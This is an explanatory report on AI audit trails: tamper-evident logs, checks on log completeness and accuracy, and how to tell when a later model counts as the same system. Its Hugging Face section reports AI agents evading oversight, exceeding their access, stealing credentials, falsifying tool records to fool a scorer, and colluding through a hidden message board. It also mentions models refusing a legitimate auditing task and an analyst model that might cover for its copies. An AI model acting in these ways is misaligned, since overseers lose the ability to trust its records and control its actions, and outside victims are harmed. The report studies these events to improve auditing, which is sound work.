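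Those 48 microseconds are the median for the full system, which stores 512 bytes per entry. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection adds less than 30 microseconds per action, which is little compared with the time a tool call takes to read a file or query a database. On the five real coding-agent runs, the difference was about 14 microseconds. The slowest one per cent of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more, because closing a batch requires preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. A production system could submit these transactions in the background.

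The cost of publication depends on the network and the batch size. The researchers measured the computation needed for 100 publications on a test network and used it to project the fees. They estimated that publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main network of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles many transactions and settles them on Ethereum together. These figures will change because they assume particular fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, but a roughly 3,000-fold difference is large enough to decide the choice for most operators.

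Bigger batches are cheaper but leave more entries unprotected, since an intruder can rewrite whatever the recorder has not yet published. For an agent that takes one action per second, batches of ten leave entries unprotected for up to ten seconds and cost about $23 per 100,000 entries on layer 2. Batches of a thousand reduce the cost to 23 cents but lengthen the gap to about 17 minutes. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, and at these prices there is little reason to accept so long a gap.

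### Where to publish, and whom to trust

A verifier has to trust somebody or something at every place of publication. The table draws mainly on Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison and adds write-once storage and newspapers.

| Where the root is kept | What a verifier has to trust | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the operator's machines | The operator | The operator |
| Write-once storage | Whoever has custody of the storage | Internal auditors |
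| A digest signed and sent out by the operator | The holder of the signing key | Anyone who received the digest and has the public key |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Parties that accepted the authority in advance |
| A transparency log | The log's operator | Parties that agreed on the log in advance |
| A newspaper | That copies survive in many places | Anyone who can find a copy |
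| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running and does not reverse old records | Anyone with the entry and its proof |

*Auditable Agents* ranks the integrity of logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, up to signed. But an operator that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so the signature is useful against the operator only if somebody else kept the earlier version. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a similar objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers, which issues chained digests of its logs. They object that this relies on Amazon, which is unacceptable when Amazon is a party to the dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another proposal for publishing hashes of agent records on a blockchain, likewise warns that a tamper-evident log run by the same organisation still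 requires everyone to trust that organisation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. Two organisations that have agreed on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping authority cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. This could happen when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, harm follows, and each company disputes what the other authorised.

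That is a fairly narrow case. BankGPT's bank has a regulator, and if the bank emailed it each day's root, the bank could no longer rewrite earlier days without risking discovery. A blockchain would add little except for customers who distrust both the bank and the regulator. The researchers did not test their system against any of the cheaper alternatives, so their argument for the blockchain rests only on their analysis of trust.

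Even with a blockchain, the operator has to tell verifiers separately and in advance which address belongs to the recorder, for instance in a signed statement. Otherwise the operator could publish two histories under two addresses and choose between them later. The blockchain also holds only the roots, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, a root proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

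### What the guarantee covers

If a verifier has a genuine root that the operator published before an attacker took control of the recording machine, the verifier's check will detect any later edit, deletion or reordering of the entries under that root. Entries written after the takeover have no such protection. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey explain that a compromised machine will write whatever the attacker wants. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Preventing deletion requires write-once media or a paper printout.

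Schneier and Kelsey's scheme gives some protection to entries written between the last published root and the takeover. The recording machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret key. For each new entry, the recording machine uses the key to compute a tag over the chain so far, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder finds only the latest key and cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier ones, so they can delete old entries but not forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can recompute all the others and will detect the damage when it next receives the log. The scheme is unnecessary if the two machines always have a fast, reliable connection, because the recording machine can then send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it.

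In practice, many logging systems queue events and process them slightly later, so an attacker who gains control quickly enough can alter events from before the takeover while they are still unprotected in the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids this delay by computing the tag immediately. The system also encrypts its stored tags, because an earlier system left them readable, which let an attacker delete recent entries and restore an older tag.

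Software errors can also undermine a sound design. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues examined the log protection in journald, a logging system used by many versions of Linux, and found several vulnerabilities where the program departed from the assumptions of the theory. The developers have since adopted their corrections. An auditor told that a log is cryptographically protected still has reason to ask which software protects it and who has tested that software.

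Schneier and Kelsey were mainly concerned with an honest machine that an attacker later captures. In an audit of an AI company, the operator may be the suspect and may never have been honest. Crosby and Wallach address this harder case by distrusting the party that keeps the log from the outset. Publication still helps, because it commits the operator to one account at a known time, before the operator can tell which entries will matter in a later dispute.

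A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries or omit events. If the engineer who released the prompt template recorded a colleague's name instead of their own, the published root would protect the false name just as well as the real one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that leaving out an action keeps the signed entries and published hashes intact, so the checks would also succeed if the release had never been logged.

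## When an intact log is incomplete or false

Someone who calls a log reliable may mean that nobody has altered its entries, that it contains every relevant event, that its entries are true, or that a reader can find the entries that matter. A log can have any of these properties and lack another. Suppose an engineer gives BankGPT a new prompt template at 14:00 and turns off an output filter at 14:20, and a manager approves the template at 15:00. The table shows four logs of these events, each with a single fault.

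| Fault | What went wrong | What is still sound |
|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | The engineer entered 14:02 for the filter change and silently corrected it to 14:20 the next day | All three events are there, true and easy to find |
| Missing event | The engineer turned off the filter from a console that does not report to the log | The other two entries are unaltered, true and easy to find |
| False entry | A bug in the settings tool made it record the filter as switched on | All three entries are there, unaltered and easy to find |
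| Buried entry | The filter change appears as "config update 7" among 40,000 entries | All three entries are there, unaltered and true |

A check against a hash published that evening would detect the engineer's correction, which made the log more accurate, but the other three logs would pass.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their Flight Recorder. The recorder sits at the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, so it misses actions that take another route and messages that agents exchange by other means. If someone suppresses an event before the recorder writes it, the current batch of entries closes normally without it. The researchers suggest, but have not built, a version that runs the gateway on protected hardware, which would sign a statement identifying the software it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator had not disabled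 the recorder, although a stolen key or a route around the gateway would still defeat the check.

A missing entry leaves nothing to examine, so an investigator needs a second record of the same events to check whether a log is complete. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had two such records. They also had to deal with false entries and far more text than anyone could read.

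### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents left one another notes in a shared store of software packages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

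Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers without breaking into anything, but according to their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the mistaken belief gave the agents a reason to tamper with the records of their own actions. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer.

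Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board or its significance. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

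### The terms of the investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | Seven, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the benchmark's role |
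| Out of scope | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose, whether it formed part of a pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| Data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some at the investigators' request, with no direct access to its infrastructure |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices |
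| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms in outline; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but could not rerun it with different instructions to find out what had prompted the behaviour.

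OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so other passages are paraphrased. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but they had seen the removed material and could have refused to make the statement.

### How much of the activity the transcripts contained

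On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete this material was.

On their second visit, the investigators tested the transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The transcripts were long and detailed, but by this estimate they were missing most of the attack.

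For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in that period. A sample of 100 is a little small for that claim, since it doesn't by itself rule out a true figure slightly below 95 per cent.

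Wijk and colleagues give a lower figure for the share of activity that the transcripts recorded, a bit over 90 per cent. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's container (the closed environment it worked in) reset to an earlier state. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

This method is only as reliable as the record it uses for comparison. The agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it closely.

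The investigators also could not be certain that the board itself was unaltered. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. However, by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board's contents somewhere else on 13 July, the investigators could have settled the question in minutes.

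The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which any audit trail should include. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a website's response. When they hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test favoured stretches where the known times were close together, so it may understate the typical error. Such errors can make the order of events uncertain. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators suspect an error in the transcript, the estimated time or the classification.

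### Transcripts with false entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified tool records, so the command or result shown did not match what had really happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and obvious to a reader who looked at the right passage. They found no agent that had falsified many records for a larger aim. Where the agents' reasoning gave a purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

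OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. The records were still false because OpenAI's system had logged entries that were already false.

The figure of 96 is a minimum because the AI classifier that produced it missed several cases the investigators know of, including one by the agent that started the message board. An earlier search for deception found none of the falsification, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit.

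More skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues doubt that this happened. If it had, they would expect to find cases of intermediate skill between the crude tests and a perfect forgery, and they found none. Their argument is somewhat persuasive because the agents developed their methods step by step and shared them on the board. But it does not rule out an agent that kept a better method to itself, and the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for reports of success.

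OpenAI's own report appears to contradict Wijk and colleagues, who say that the agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts the researchers examined. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two statements may refer to different logs or different sets of runs. The companion reports came out on the same day, and neither resolves the difference. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring would want to know which logs its monitors receive and whether those logs contain the false entries.

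### More text than anyone could read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million tokens, so a single transcript could take several working weeks. The investigators had six days on site to review 1,300 transcripts, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models, to do most of the reading. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

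The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set. In each search, the model read every transcript in portions and listed entries that matched a described behaviour, such as deceiving people. It gave each entry an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. Further AI agents read the highest-scoring entries and a random sample of others, checked some of them against the transcripts, and wrote up the results. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

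The AI analysts' summaries were too long, at well over a thousand pages. They were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For some searches, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

The investigators also caught several errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The investigators expect that other errors went unnoticed.

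Errors of judgement are harder to count. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the episode for the investigators and concluded that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

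### How often AI auditors are wrong

The investigation could not measure its own error rate because nobody knew the right answers. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used transcripts that people had already labelled, which METR had published in October 2025 and used to test AI auditors. They repeated METR's test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two other recent Claude models refused to do the task, and the researchers did not reword the prompt because they wanted their results to be comparable with METR's.

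At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had instructed a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the detection rate for spontaneous sandbagging could be quite different.

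A 5 per cent false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, and agents sandbagged in 100 of them. At the rates above, the auditor would flag 80 of those and 495 innocent ones, and miss the other 20 cases. About one flag in seven would be correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 20 but cause more false alarms.

For this reason, Hall and Thompson consider the AI auditors they tested unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for them. In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of transcripts, and the arithmetic gives back the true figure of 1 per cent:

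(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

I think the optimism about estimates needs a caveat for rare behaviour. If the real false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were 6 per cent instead of 5, the same calculation would give 2.3 per cent, more than double the behaviour's true rate. A company would therefore have to check a fair number of its own transcripts by hand before it could trust the estimate.

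Human labels also fail as an answer key when a falsified transcript fools the labelers, because an AI auditor that is fooled too will be marked correct.

### Objections to the investigation

One objection is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the limits. It chose the dates, and the period ended before agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreed questions excluded the causes of the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, including on emphasis and tone.

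The investigators reply, in part, that they disclosed all this. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data, which they call an excellent precedent. The reply is convincing on the completeness of the transcripts, because the extra visits raised coverage from about 30 to over 90 per cent and the tracing test confirmed it. It does not address the excluded questions. A reader can trust much of what the report says about 7 to 13 July and still not know whether something similar, or worse, happened in other weeks.

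Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

Another objection is that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved, so the investigators were asking a model to report on misconduct in which other copies of it had taken part. The investigators acknowledge this problem. They noticed no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed, and they suggest that reading the transcripts might have made it more likely to collude. They also say that they checked passages by hand where they could, that better prompts improved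 the results somewhat, and that the work would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

That last point justifies using an AI model, but not necessarily this one. OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send raw transcripts to a competitor's service, but it could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines. That model might have been less accurate, but it would have been less likely to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, so using it to reread even part of the material could have exposed some of Sol's errors.

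### Writing the record out of reach

The agents could reach some of the log files in their containers, and they often edited them. Their edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI's system recorded those separately. As far as anyone could find, no agent changed an earlier entry in those transcripts. If a system can act on its surroundings, its operators should therefore keep its record somewhere the system cannot reach and send each entry off the system's machine immediately. An immediate, permanent copy elsewhere would probably have prevented the container resets from erasing parts of the transcripts.

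Storing the log elsewhere protects old entries, but new entries can still be false. The falsified tool records entered OpenAI's transcripts because the logging system relied on reports from machines that the agents had taken over. To detect false records, an operator also needs observations from outside those machines, such as the network traffic leaving them or the requests arriving at the package store. If the transcript contains a harmless command but the package store received an unexplained request at the same moment, one of the two records is wrong or incomplete.

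The two companies' records supported each other in a similar way. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so they could have reached its records too, but to hide the connection they would have had to alter the evidence at both companies consistently.

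An operator also has to keep checking which logs are out of the agents' reach. When the message board started on 8 July, the agents using it had only the ordinary permissions for installing software packages. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure and could reach any log stored on it.

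## When a later version counts as the same system

Every entry in an audit trail refers to a system by name or number. Someone reading the entry a year later has to decide whether the system now running under that identifier is the one the entry describes. "The same system" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether an old test result still applies often have different meanings in mind.

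### Four relations

Two systems have identical weights if their weight files match byte for byte, which anyone who holds both files can check by comparing hashes. They have identical configurations if everything else that shapes their behaviour matches too, including the system prompt and the hardware.

Two systems behave equivalently if they give the same kinds of answer equally often, within a stated margin, on a stated set of inputs. Small differences can add up over a series of versions. Suppose each new version of a model refuses harmful requests one percentage point less often than the one before. Each passes an equivalence test against its predecessor with a two-point margin, but version 11 refuses ten points less often than version 1. An operator who wants to rely on an old approval should therefore compare each release with the approved version, not just with the previous one.

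Recorded descent holds when an unbroken series of logged steps, such as fine-tuning runs and prompt edits, leads from the earlier system to the later one, even if the two hardly resemble each other. Similar performance does not establish descent, because two models from rival companies can do equally well on a test without sharing any history.

The relations come apart in practice:

| Case | Identical weights | Identical configuration | Equivalent behaviour | Recorded descent |
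|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new system prompt | Yes | No | Sometimes | If someone logged the edit |
| Compressed weights | No | No | Often close, with exceptions | If someone logged the compression |
| Agent keeps its memory, new model | No | No | Unlikely in detail | For the memory, perhaps not for the model |
| Retired model restored from a checkpoint | Yes | Seldom | Probably close | Yes, from an earlier point in the line |

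### Same weights, different system

On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. The company withdrew the line on 20 April. Customers who used the same models through the API, the direct interface for programmers, saw no change. An auditor who compared hashes of the weights would have found that they matched throughout.

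In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made extremist statements on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt, not the underlying model (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*). The company said a code update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI tested variations of the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct (Willison, 2025).

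Keeping the prompt fixed is not enough either. In August 2025 a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server would probably stay there for follow-up questions. An auditor with a single account could easily have seen only the unaffected servers. A compiler fault in the same period gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A full description of the configuration would then have to include how busy the server was.

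### Compressed weights

Models that run on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies. Quantization rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. The compressed copy has a completely different hash, but people commonly assume that it behaves almost the same as the original.

Average scores are poor evidence for that assumption. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that a model and its compressed copy can both score 75 per cent and still answer different questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, they might share as few as 50 correct answers. The paper proposes measuring this overlap, which it calls "correctness agreement".

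Refusals can shift as well. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, in which the model continued a compliant reply that the researcher had begun. Kaya then made other copies with errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real rounding errors or by drawing random ones. On average, these left refusals almost unchanged. A different 4-bit format also produced neither shift. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding and could not have been predicted from the number of bits or the size of the error.

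An auditor can apply a model's test results to a compressed copy only after someone has compared the two on the behaviour in question. This comparison is needed even for larger models, which may be less sensitive to compression.

### New model, old memory

Suppose a bank replaces the model behind its assistant but keeps the assistant's notes on each customer. To a customer, it is still the same assistant, because it has the notes about their mortgage and the promises made in June. The bank should probably treat those promises as still in force. But the safety tests were run on the old model, and the assistant's good conduct so far, which may be why staff gave it access to payments, was also the old model's. The new model may also interpret the notes differently than the old one would have.

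For an agent, losing its memory can matter as much as a change of model. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code while trying to save costs. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. The weights stayed the same, but the agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

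### Restoring a retired model

Restoring an archived checkpoint recovers the exact weights, and a hash comparison can prove it. The environment the model ran in is harder to restore. If OpenAI restored the encrypted model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, investigators could query the same weights. To test how the attack arose, they would also need the tools, the benchmark and the shared store of messages as they were in July.

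When an operator restores an earlier version of a model, the last training entry in the log no longer describes the running system. The operator has to log the restoration as a separate event so that readers of the log can tell which version is in service.

### Choosing a relation for the purpose

An investigator who wants to recompute a recorded answer needs the identical configuration, including the serving software. A researcher with a finding about a model's internals needs identical weights but can usually ignore the output filters. For a safety test, a regulator might accept a version that behaves equivalently on the matters tested, provided someone has checked this recently. A court deciding which company is responsible for a modified model will mostly care about records showing which model it was derived from.

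If the relation is so strict that a certificate lapses whenever the operator updates its serving software, the auditor might have to renew the certificate every few days. Too loose a relation allows a compressed copy to be certified on another model's safety record. The EU AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market uses a different threshold, a significant change in design, and none of the four relations determines whether a system has crossed it.

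### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, ask what has to be true of a name before a claim about the named system can be reused. They start from a function that they call a resolution:

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

I is a set of identifiers, such as model names, and S is the set of configurations relevant to some class of security claims. A context C is a set of occasions on which people use an identifier, such as those within a period, a country, a group of users or some combination of these. For an identifier i and an occasion c, r(i; c) is the configuration that the user reaches, or ⊥ if the identifier leads to no configuration.

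An identifier i has referential stability over C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A name can therefore be stable for a week but not for a year, or in France but not across Europe.

Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of a project, is a familiar comparison. It identifies each saved version by a hash of its content, so the identifier always refers to the same version. A tag, such as a release name, is supposed to stay on one version, but someone can move it. A branch name moves to each new version by design.

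A claim about the system called i, for use in context C, is *bound* if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. The second condition is needed because a name that never resolves to anything also counts as stable. Otherwise, the claim is *unbound*. An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that someone tested, but people who have only the name cannot reliably find that configuration again.

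The claim "Model M refuses requests for malware" combines two assertions. The first is that some configuration refused such requests in a test. The second is that people who use the name M in a given context reach that configuration. If a second laboratory repeats the test and gets a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the name may have led to another system. The laboratory cannot tell which unless the name keeps referring to the same configuration.

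S reflects the choice of relation. A name stays stable under a new system prompt if S distinguishes configurations only by their weights, but not if S also includes prompts. C has to include the occasion of the test. Otherwise, a claim could count as bound because the name was stable all summer, even though the auditor had tested a different configuration in spring.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but they give no general test for which differences are material. Kaya's results suggest that the size of a change is not enough to determine whether it is material.

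### Six model names over two months

Some responses from OpenAI's API include a short string called the system fingerprint, which the company's documentation says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names, between 11 March and 10 May 2026. For each measurement, they sent 100 requests from one account in the United States, with the prompt, random seed and other settings fixed.

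| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names are snapshots, which OpenAI documents as fixed versions. Each had fewer distinct fingerprints than the undated name for the same model, but still many more than one.

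The researchers held their own side constant, so the variation must come from OpenAI's, but the weights did not necessarily change. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the fingerprint, and a new software release or a different type of server might alter it. If the company runs many slightly different groups of servers at once, the fingerprint will vary from request to request even when nobody changes anything. The study counted fingerprints and did not compare the answers that came with them, so it does not show whether any of these differences affected behaviour.

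The undated gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, about 94 per cent of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend partly on the model, or on servers reserved for it, and partly on things that change far more often. For gpt-4.1, 67 of the 223 fingerprints never appeared under the dated name. They may be rare values that the sample missed, or the undated name may sometimes have pointed elsewhere.

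Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that OpenAI's fingerprint field cannot serve as a stable reference, and their data fully support this. They also say that no endpoint, dated or not, resolved stably enough, which goes further than their evidence. By their own definition, instability requires material differences, and a change in a string of unknown meaning cannot establish those. A constant fingerprint would not have proved much either, since OpenAI alone decides what the string covers. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

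### "It was certified in March"

People rarely spell out the reasoning that carries an old audit result forward. Written out, it looks like this:

1. In March, an auditor tested a configuration and found that it met the standard.
2. In March, the product's name led customers to that configuration.
3. The name leads customers to the same configuration today.
4. A configuration that met the standard in March still meets it today.
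5. Therefore, the system that customers reach today meets the standard.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 depends on the quality of the audit. Premise 2 needs checking when the auditor audited a pre-release version, which is common. Premise 4 is safe for a fixed set of test questions but weaker for a standard such as resistance to attack, because people keep inventing new attacks.

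For hosted AI systems, the argument fails at premise 3. The premise is sometimes false, and more often nobody outside the company can tell whether it is true. The certificate then becomes unbound, meaning that the March audit no longer gives a reason to think the system meets the standard, even though it may.

One way to repair the argument is to replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that no change since March has affected whether the system meets the standard. Someone then has to list the changes and test those that might matter. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This works only if the auditor learns of the change, and OpenAI did not announce the relevant change in April 2025.

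### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) show that the name GPT-4o covered several configurations within a week.

| Date | What users of "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT reached |
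|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24 to 25 April | Either version, while the rollout was under way |
| 25 to 27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April | The updated version with a changed system prompt |
| 28 April, for about 24 hours | Either version, while the rollback was under way |
| After that | The earlier version again |

This was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, and the model kept the same name throughout. OpenAI did not announce this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

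Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. It would be more accurate to call those evaluations "unbound", because a finding from mid-April remained true of the version the researchers had tested, and ChatGPT users were using that version again by the end of the month. OpenAI's account does not mention whether the company also withdrew the emergency change to the system prompt, so an outsider could not be sure that the whole configuration had returned.

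### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025, reports emerged that people were using Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) linked the abuse to a new feature that let users alter pictures on X. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that it is still unclear which model version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a remedy.

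Other unknowns may have mattered more than the model version. *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that by 9 January, users needed a paid subscription to generate images on X but not in the separate Grok app. Days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). What Grok would do therefore depended on the app, the country and, for a time, whether the user had paid, and a version number for the weights would not have shown any of these.

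Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January. With samples this small, the fall could be chance. X and xAI did not answer when the reporters asked what had changed between the two rounds. The tests provided good evidence that the chatbot still produced such images, but almost no evidence about whether it was still the same system.

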